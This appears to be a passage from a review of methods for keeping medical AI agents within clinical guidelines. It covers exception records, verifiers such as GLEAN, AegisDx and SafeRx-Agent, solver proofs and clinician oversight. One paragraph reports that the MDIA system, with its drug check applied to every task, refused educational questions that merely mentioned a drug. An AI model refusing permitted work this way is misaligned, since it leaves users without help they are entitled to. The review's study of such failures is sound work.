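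*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) describes a less obvious case. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen ankles and low potassium, and often missed her medication. Her heart drug, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to remove the fluid had worsened her potassium deficiency. Her physician replaced diltiazem, lowered the furosemide dose and simplified her medication regimen. The medical chatbot OpenEvidence recommended a higher furosemide dose and two more drugs, in an answer it described as guideline-directed.

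This case shows that a rule based only on the patient's present condition can leave out relevant history. Increasing the diuretic for fluid overload fits her symptoms, but the right decision depends on which drug came first and what it caused. Kaul and Khurshid chose the case to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

The trials behind a guideline may also have enrolled different patients. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points in people with healthy kidneys and raises it by 5 points in people with weak kidneys. If 80% of a trial's participants have healthy kidneys, the average effect is a benefit of 3 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5). In a clinic where only 20% have healthy kidneys, the same drug causes an average harm of 3 points. An analyst who knows the effect in each group can recalculate the average for the clinic:

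average effect in the clinic = Σₓ τ(x) P(x in the clinic)

Here τ(x) is the effect in patients with characteristics x. If the trial excluded people with poor kidney function, as Dig-RHD did, it provides no estimate of τ(x) for them.

Kaul and Khurshid cite estimates that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time, partly because of outdated training or gaps in their knowledge. We therefore can't assume that most departures from guidelines are justified.

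### Recording a departure without making every limit optional

An agent that may ignore any rule when it has a good explanation has only soft constraints, because a language model can nearly always produce an explanation. Developers could instead decide in advance which rules allow departures, and require a structured record for each one. For the 87-year-old patient, the record might look like this:

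| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Increase the diuretic for fluid overload, with the version in force that day |
| Patient fact | Diltiazem is on the current medication list |
| Reason | The swelling is probably a side effect of diltiazem |
| Alternative | Replace diltiazem and lower the furosemide dose |
| Approval | A named clinician |
| Review | Check swelling and potassium in two weeks |

Some rules allow exceptions. A program permits an action only if every rule the action breaks is one of these and has an approved, unexpired exception record for this patient. The agent can draft the record but can't approve it. The constraint remains hard because no estimated benefit can replace the approved record. A rule against a fatal overdose would allow no exceptions, so no explanation could let the agent break it. If a clinician believes that a rule without exceptions is wrong, the agent should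 stop and leave the decision to the hospital's ordinary procedures.

Experience with doctors suggests that such records can be trustworthy. In a study by Stephen Persell and colleagues, reported in Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, reviewers judged 94% of the medical exceptions that physicians recorded to be appropriate. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* notes that the review also uncovered misconceptions, and it cautions that results could differ elsewhere or where doctors have a financial incentive. An agent's reasons may be less reliable, since the models in MedPIC-Bench often mentioned the deciding fact and still gave the wrong answer. The clinician therefore has to judge whether the recorded fact justifies the departure.

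Training can help an agent apply exceptions that people have already identified. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2025) taught a small model to calculate organ failure scores, including exceptions for certain long-term illnesses and treatments. The model applied these exceptions almost perfectly, even to unfamiliar diagnosis codes from a known group. But the exceptions came from the literature or were artificial, and the study did not test whether the model could recognise a new one.

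The records also affect how a hospital should measure guideline conformity. Suppose eight of ten patients received appropriate care, one of them through a justified departure. If the hospital leaves that patient out, its score falls from 8/10 to 7/9. Counting approved departures as appropriate and reporting their number separately would be fairer.

If clinicians keep departing from the same rule for the same reason, the rule probably needs a new exception, which the hospital can add in a new version after review. But these departures only reveal rules that are too strict. If someone has lowered the kidney threshold for digoxin by mistake, the engine will allow unsafe doses and nobody will need to record a departure. To find such errors, the hospital has to compare its rules with their sources and investigate harm among patients whose treatment broke no rule.

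## How can a recommendation be checked before anyone acts on it?

Suppose an agent recommends a standard dose of digoxin for a patient with heart failure and healthy kidneys, and explains that the drug will prolong the patient's life. Before anyone gives the drug, a check could address three separate questions:

- Does the action obey the rules? It does, because the kidney rule allows a standard dose for this patient.
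- Does the stated reasoning support it? It doesn't, because the DIG trial found almost the same mortality with digoxin as with placebo.
- Would it help the patient? It might, because fewer patients on digoxin went into hospital for worsening heart failure.

A program can determine exactly whether a recommendation follows the rules, provided it has the right rules and facts. A language model or a clinician usually checks the reasoning. No one can tell from the recommendation alone whether the treatment would help, so tests of checking systems tend to use a substitute, such as whether the diagnosis was correct or whether a doctor prescribed the same drugs.

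### Rating each step against a guideline

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, present GLEAN, which estimates the probability that an agent's diagnosis is correct. It works in five steps:

1. A program retrieves guidelines that are relevant to the agent's final diagnosis.
2. For each step the agent took, such as ordering a blood test, a language model judges whether the step fits a guideline. The rating s is the probability the model gives to "yes", divided by the total probability it gives to "yes" and "no".
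3. If there are several guidelines, the program keeps the lowest and the average rating for each step.
4. The program converts the ratings to log-odds and adds them up. The last step counts in full, the one before it counts half, the one before that a quarter, and so on.
5. A small statistical model, fitted to 100 diagnoses whose correctness the team knew, turns the total into a probability.

For T steps and a single guideline, the last two steps are

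S = Σₜ 0.5^(T−t) log(sₜ / (1 − sₜ))

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wS + b))

where w and b come from the fitting. Suppose an agent takes three steps with ratings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. The log-odds are 0.41, −0.85 and 2.20, so S = 0.25 × 0.41 − 0.5 × 0.85 + 2.20 = 1.88. If w is 1 and b is 0, the probability that the diagnosis is correct is 87%.

GLEAN consults further guidelines only when the result is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest at a probability of 50%, and the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to probabilities between about 20% and 80% if the formula uses natural logarithms. In that range, the program retrieves one more guideline for the diagnosis and two for competing diagnoses. It then corrects each rating:

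corrected log-odds = log-odds − 0.2 × (log-odds for the best-fitting rival guideline)

Fever and abdominal pain fit both diverticulitis and appendicitis, for example, so a step that found them would count for less.

### How good are GLEAN's probabilities?

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on diagnoses by two Qwen models, which requested examinations and tests as in Hager and colleagues' study of abdominal pain. They chose the cases so that half the diagnoses were wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B, which was both the agent and the judge. The first number in each cell is the chance that the check scores a correct diagnosis higher than a wrong one; guessing would give 0.5. The number in brackets is the share of diagnoses that were wrong, among the half that the check scored highest.

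| Check | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without a guideline | 0.82 (27%) | 0.75 (22%) | 0.77 (42%) |
| Agreement among 16 attempts | 0.91 (17%) | 0.85 (14%) | 0.82 (37%) |
| GLEAN with one guideline | 0.91 (18%) | 0.89 (11%) | 0.84 (36%) |
| GLEAN with three guidelines and extra checks | 0.99 (4%) | 0.96 (5%) | 0.91 (28%) |

The high error rate for pancreatitis may not be due to GLEAN's ranking. If more than half of the pancreatitis diagnoses were wrong, even a perfect ranking would have put some wrong ones in the top half.

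With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, GLEAN scored 0.63 when the judge received an empty placeholder instead of the guideline, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the full text. Fitting the statistical model hardly changed the ranking, but it reduced the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of correct diagnoses from 22 percentage points to 4. GLEAN was also used to choose between diagnoses. When Qwen3-30B attempted each case 16 times and GLEAN picked the best attempt, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 78.3%, compared with 70.0% for picking the most common answer.

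The probabilities would not carry over directly to a hospital, because they presumably reflect the test's even split between right and wrong diagnoses. With that split, 87% means the evidence favours a correct diagnosis by about 6.5 to 1. The same evidence should give a probability of about 98% for an agent that is right nine times in ten, and about 62% for one that is right one time in five. A hospital would have to refit the model on its own cases.

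GLEAN's weighting of steps also suits diagnosis better than treatment safety. In a five-step consultation, the first step counts a sixteenth as much as the last. That is reasonable for a first impression that later tests may overturn, but a penicillin allergy that a patient mentions at the start matters just as much when the agent prescribes a drug.

### Diagnoses that must not be missed

The most probable diagnosis can be unsafe to act on if a rarer, deadlier disease would explain the same symptoms. *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis* (Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2026) describes AegisDx, a system that requires a search for such diseases. Its language-model components each have a fixed role and pass structured results to one another through checkpoints. They draw up a broad list of possible diagnoses, screen for dangerous ones, check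 the reasoning against retrieved medical evidence and propose next steps.

The team compared AegisDx with its underlying model, GPT-oss-120B, on published cases. AegisDx included the correct diagnosis in its top three in 62.7% of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 51.4% for the model alone. The figures were 59.9% and 52.1% for cases from *JAMA*, and 85.7% and 68.6% for emergency medicine cases. For the emergency cases, physicians had also agreed on which diagnoses must not be missed. AegisDx included at least one of these in its top three in 78.0% of cases, compared with 52.0% for the model alone.

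That is a large improvement, but a list counts as a success if it includes just one dangerous diagnosis. If a patient with chest pain could have a heart attack, a torn aorta or a clot in the lungs, a list that includes only the heart attack passes. The measure also doesn't count the extra scans and blood tests that a longer list of dangerous diseases could lead to.

In a blinded comparison on 43 real emergency department notes, physicians gave AegisDx an average safety score of 4.55 out of 5 and GPT-5 a score of 4.31. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.0002), and it doesn't show whether any patient would have been treated differently.

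*VeriDx* (2026) checks more systematically whether an agent has done enough to justify a diagnosis. Each disease has a profile of obligations, such as evidence to check and similar diseases to distinguish it from, and the system marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. A diagnosis of collapsed lung, for instance, might require a chest scan and a search for signs of a clot. If the agent did neither, both obligations would remain unresolved even if the diagnosis turned out to be right. A lucky guess is therefore less likely to pass, but someone has to write each profile, and the check would miss any disease left out of it.

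### Checking a list of drugs

A program can check prescriptions more directly, because reference tables list many dangerous combinations. *SafeRx-Agent* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines such tables with a language model. Specialist agents propose drugs for a patient in intensive care, and another model merges their proposals. A program then looks up every pair of drugs in a table of interactions, and every pairing of a drug with a diagnosis in a table of contraindications. For each warning, a language model decides whether to keep or remove the drug, and it might keep a combination that the patient has tolerated before.

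The lookup always gives the same result for the same input, but the model makes the final decision, so this is a soft constraint. The table below shows results before and after the safety check on 1,586 patients.

| Model | Interaction rate | Contraindication rate | Drugs per patient | F1 against doctors' prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4% → 28.2% | 0.78% → 0.28% | 8.7 → 6.2 | 0.41 → 0.39 |
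| Gemma 3 27B | 66.8% → 37.0% | 0.86% → 0.30% | 9.7 → 6.8 | 0.39 → 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.6% → 35.9% | 0.44% → 0.37% | 7.4 → 6.5 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% → 79.8% | 0.76% → 0.30% | 15.8 → 14.4 | 0.43 → 0.42 |
| Doctors | 30.1% | 0.43% | 9.2 | – |

The rates are useful mainly for comparing rows. The paper describes them in two ways: as the share of patients with at least one problem, and as rates scaled to the doctors' prescriptions. The first can hardly be right, because one result on a second dataset, 0.06% of 901 patients, would be about half a patient.

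The check reduces warnings, but some of the reduction comes from prescribing less. GPT-5.2's 8.7 drugs form about 34 pairs, whereas 6.2 drugs form about 16, so removing drugs at random would also have removed about half the pairs. The removals weren't random, since the remaining drugs matched the doctors' choices more often than before. Still, the doctors had prescribed roughly a quarter of the drugs the check removed.

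The same interaction tables trigger the warnings and measure the improvement, so an interaction missing from them would not appear in either. TWOSIDES, the table of drug pairs, is built from reports of side effects, and some pairs may look dangerous because of the illnesses they are used to treat (confounding by indication). Doctors also knowingly accept many interactions and monitor the patient, so a lower interaction rate than theirs does not necessarily mean better care. Wang and colleagues say that clinicians still need to assess the system's safety judgements and that the system needs testing in real practice.

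The result also depends on how precisely the system names a drug. When the team replaced its drug codes with the broader categories that most earlier studies use, the interaction rate of the doctors' own prescriptions rose from 30.1% to 64.0%. A check on broad categories would therefore produce many warnings about drugs that don't interact.

Too many warnings can make a system less useful even when no patient is involved. *MDIA* (2026) describes cooperating diagnostic agents that must check each drug against the patient's condition when the system writes a document. For example, if asked to translate a leaflet that recommends the diarrhoea drug loperamide to someone with a fever, the system should add a warning or refuse. When the developers applied the check to every kind of task, the system's score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50 because the model refused to answer educational questions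 that merely mentioned a drug.

### What can a solver prove?

Lookups and ratings check one recommendation at a time, while a solver can check a set of rules and prove that they never allow a particular mistake. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, applies this method to safety invariants, statements that must hold for every possible input to the rules.

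The solver is Z3, which Xie and Du used to find conflicts between guidelines. To prove an invariant, the program uses Z3 to search for an input that violates it. If Z3 shows that no such input exists, the invariant holds for every input. If one exists, Z3 returns it as a counterexample.

One of the paper's examples is the American Academy of Pediatrics guideline for babies aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. A baby with any of four high-risk results, or with a positive urine test, should not go home. With 53 possible ages in days and five yes-or-no findings, there are 53 × 2⁵ = 1,696 possible patients. Z3 looks for one who satisfies

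(high-risk result ∨ positive urine test) ∧ discharged

where ∨ means "or". It found none in a faithful version of the rules. The team then made a deliberate mistake by leaving the neutrophil count, a measure of one type of white blood cell, out of the discharge rule. Z3 returned a 22-day-old baby with a neutrophil count above 4,000 and otherwise normal results, whom the faulty rules would send home.

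A counterexample like this is easy to check. A doctor can see why sending the baby home is dangerous, and a programmer can run the case through the rules to confirm the result. In another example, the team replaced "or" with "and" in a rule for severe high blood pressure in pregnancy. The counterexample was a patient with only one of her two blood pressure readings in the dangerous range, who would have received no urgent treatment under the changed rule.

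The method also covers care over several visits. For example, if a doctor records that a patient needs help with housing, that need should stay open until someone deals with it. A counterexample is a sequence of events, such as several visits after which a faulty rule closes the need although nobody has helped. The solver first checks sequences up to a fixed length. It then tries to extend the proof to sequences of any length by induction, showing that a violation can't follow a long enough run of safe steps.

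### Testing the solver

The same paper presents CIV-Bench, a set of 832 computer-generated rule sets, each with a safety property specified by a physician. The rules cover eight areas, including triage, drug safety, self-harm and patients' treatment preferences, plus a group of computationally difficult problems. The rules violate the safety property in 612 of the sets and satisfy it in the other 220.

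A program established the correct answers without a solver by trying every possible input. For care over several visits, it explored every state that the rules could reach. It also confirmed each violation by running the rules on a specific example.

| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
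| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random inputs | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Random testing is likely to miss a violation that depends on a rare combination of conditions. If one input in 10,000 violates the property, 1,000 random tests have less than a 10% chance of finding it. Developers could therefore test a rule set thoroughly by ordinary standards and still not discover that it is dangerous for a rare patient.

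GPT-5.5 found everything the solver found, so the results don't show that a solver detects more errors than a strong model. The paper argues that the solver provides a different kind of evidence, because its proof covers every input. When GPT-5.5 judges a rule set safe, the reason to believe it is its past accuracy. A developer who changes one rule can rerun the solver to get a new proof, but can't be sure that GPT-5.5 will be as accurate on the new version. The solver is also about 2,000 times faster.

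The test favoured both of them because it supplied the rules in a clean, formal notation, with no clinical notes to interpret. The rule sets were also all small enough for a program to try every input, so nobody needed a solver to check them. Solvers are more useful for larger rule sets, where trying every input would take too long, but proofs may also take longer for those sets.

Even the proof depends on the program that produces it. During the study, the team found and fixed an error that had briefly made their verifier report "holds" instead of "unknown" when the solver ran out of time. The proof also doesn't establish whether the property is medically right, whether the rules match the software that a hospital runs, or what happens outside the rules, such as when a language model misreads the baby's neutrophil count.

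### A plan for every action

*From Guardrails to Compilers*, a paper by Zheng, Chua and colleagues for a 2026 database workshop, proposes applying constraints to everything an agent does, including its searches and tool calls. A runtime, the layer of software that carries out the agent's actions, would first turn each request into a plan with compulsory checks, instead of filtering the agent's output afterwards.

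Their example is a patient with colorectal cancer that has spread and carries a KRAS mutation. The drug cetuximab blocks EGFR, a protein that signals cells to grow, but the mutation keeps the growth signal on regardless. When a doctor asks which drugs could treat this patient, the runtime would:

1. Fetch the genetic result and the medication list, using only the records that the agent may access.
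2. Have a language model draft possible treatments.
3. Compare each treatment with a table of forbidden combinations, which includes KRAS mutations and drugs that block EGFR.
4. Replace the recommendation of cetuximab with a warning, and log it.
5. Give the doctor a file that links every claim to its source, for the doctor to sign.

The runtime could skip a less important check to save time, but never a check for contraindications. Doctors could override ordinary recommendations if they signed the override and gave a reason, as with the exception records described earlier. An unsigned override or a violation of a hard constraint would count as a system failure.

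Nobody has built this runtime. Zheng and colleagues call their work a vision paper and suggest starting with one type of constraint, one connection between institutions and one signed file. They write that safety would hold "by construction", but anyone who builds the runtime would first have to show that its rules are right and that it receives the right facts. If the genetic report is a scanned page and a language model misses the mutation, step 3 will not forbid anything.

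### An error budget

An error budget shows how much each part of a system contributes to its failures. Suppose that a recommendation depends on one rule and five patient facts. The rule has an 80.1% chance of being right, as in Xie and Du's audit of 565 rules, and the model reads each fact correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that everything is right is

0.801 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.62

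Even if a flawless solver proves that the engine follows its rules for every input, 38% of recommendations would still rest on a wrong rule or a wrong fact.

| Change | Everything right |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Experts correct every rule | 77% |
| The model reads each fact correctly 99% of the time | 76% |
| Both improvements | 95% |
| No improvements, but ten facts instead of five | 48% |

Correcting the rule helps about as much here as improving how the model reads a patient's facts, but experts have to correct a rule only once, while the model has to read new facts for every patient.

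The assumption of independence is doubtful because a confusing record can cause several reading errors at once. Without that assumption, the same error rates would allow any result from 55% (if no two errors ever occur together) to 80% (if reading errors occur only when the rule is also wrong). A rule error also affects every patient the rule is applied to. Everything is right for 77% of patients when the rule is correct and for none when it is faulty, so the 62% is an average over many rules and doesn't describe the patients under any one of them.

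Some errors don't change the recommendation. For example, a patient whose tumour size is misread can still fall in the same treatment scenario. The share of correct recommendations could therefore be higher than 62%. But 95% may be optimistic for difficult records, such as the lung cancer cases in which MedDEx's small models often misread or missed evidence.

### Can a second model or a clinician catch the rest?

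LLM judges did very well on CIV-Bench and much worse in Zhang and colleagues' test of diagnoses, where a judge without a guideline ranked a correct diagnosis above a wrong one only 75% to 82% of the time. The models differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the tasks also differed. The CIV-Bench judge was given all the relevant rules and only had to reason about them, whereas the diagnosis judge had to supply the medical standard itself. A judge's average score can also look right when its individual judgements are poor, as with the surgery edits in Turk's study.

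Three physicians independently examined 30 of the CIV-Bench rule sets, and their agreement with one another was not far above chance (kappa = 0.22). By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm. They found every violation that depended on up to three conditions, but only one of the four that depended on six. People are evidently poor at tracing many interacting rules by eye, which is what solvers do best.

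Agreement was much higher when three clinicians could see GLEAN's scores while checking 50 of the agents' diagnoses for errors. Their kappa for identifying errors was 0.78, and they rated the tool's usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. However, the scores may have led all three to the same steps, and one comment praised them for showing where to review. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that the clinicians would have found the same errors without the scores.

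A model's advice can also mislead a reviewer. Zheng and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians with training in AI were 14 percentage points less accurate at diagnosis when a language model gave them plausible but wrong suggestions. If a clinician tends to accept the agent's errors, approval adds much less protection than the clinician's unaided accuracy would suggest. A hospital could reduce this effect by asking the clinician to record a judgement before seeing the agent's.

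Clinicians learn to dismiss frequent warnings. According to Zheng and colleagues, doctors override about 90% of drug interaction alerts that aren't tailored to the patient. They also cite a 2024 trial in which alerts tailored to intensive care reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations. This supports checking a drug against the patient's record, as SafeRx-Agent does, instead of issuing every warning in the table.

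The clinician may also have to do more than approve or reject a recommendation. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi et al., 2025) evaluates a system that reviews patients' medication for the UK's health service. According to *MDIA*, the system detected every case with a clinical problem but fully resolved only 46.9% of cases, mostly because it applied guidelines rigidly without considering the patient's context. Such a system is useful for choosing which patients a pharmacist should see, but it would be unsafe for the pharmacist to approve its proposed solutions without checking them.

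### What must a clinician be able to review?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

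The FDA issued updated guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026. In *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) write that the guidance relaxed key requirements for medical devices and argue that research has to keep up with the use of these tools. The condition about independent review still applies, because guidance can't change an Act of Congress. The exemption is for recommendations to professionals, so it doesn't obviously cover an agent that advises patients or places orders by itself.

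A clinician can review the basis for a rule engine's recommendation in a few minutes if the system shows the rule, its source and version, and where in the record it found each fact. The basis for a language model's recommendation is much harder to identify, because the justification the model writes may not describe how it reached its answer. In R-LLMC, the sepsis system described earlier, the language model that explains the dose has no part in choosing it, so a doctor who reads only that explanation has not reviewed the basis for the dose.
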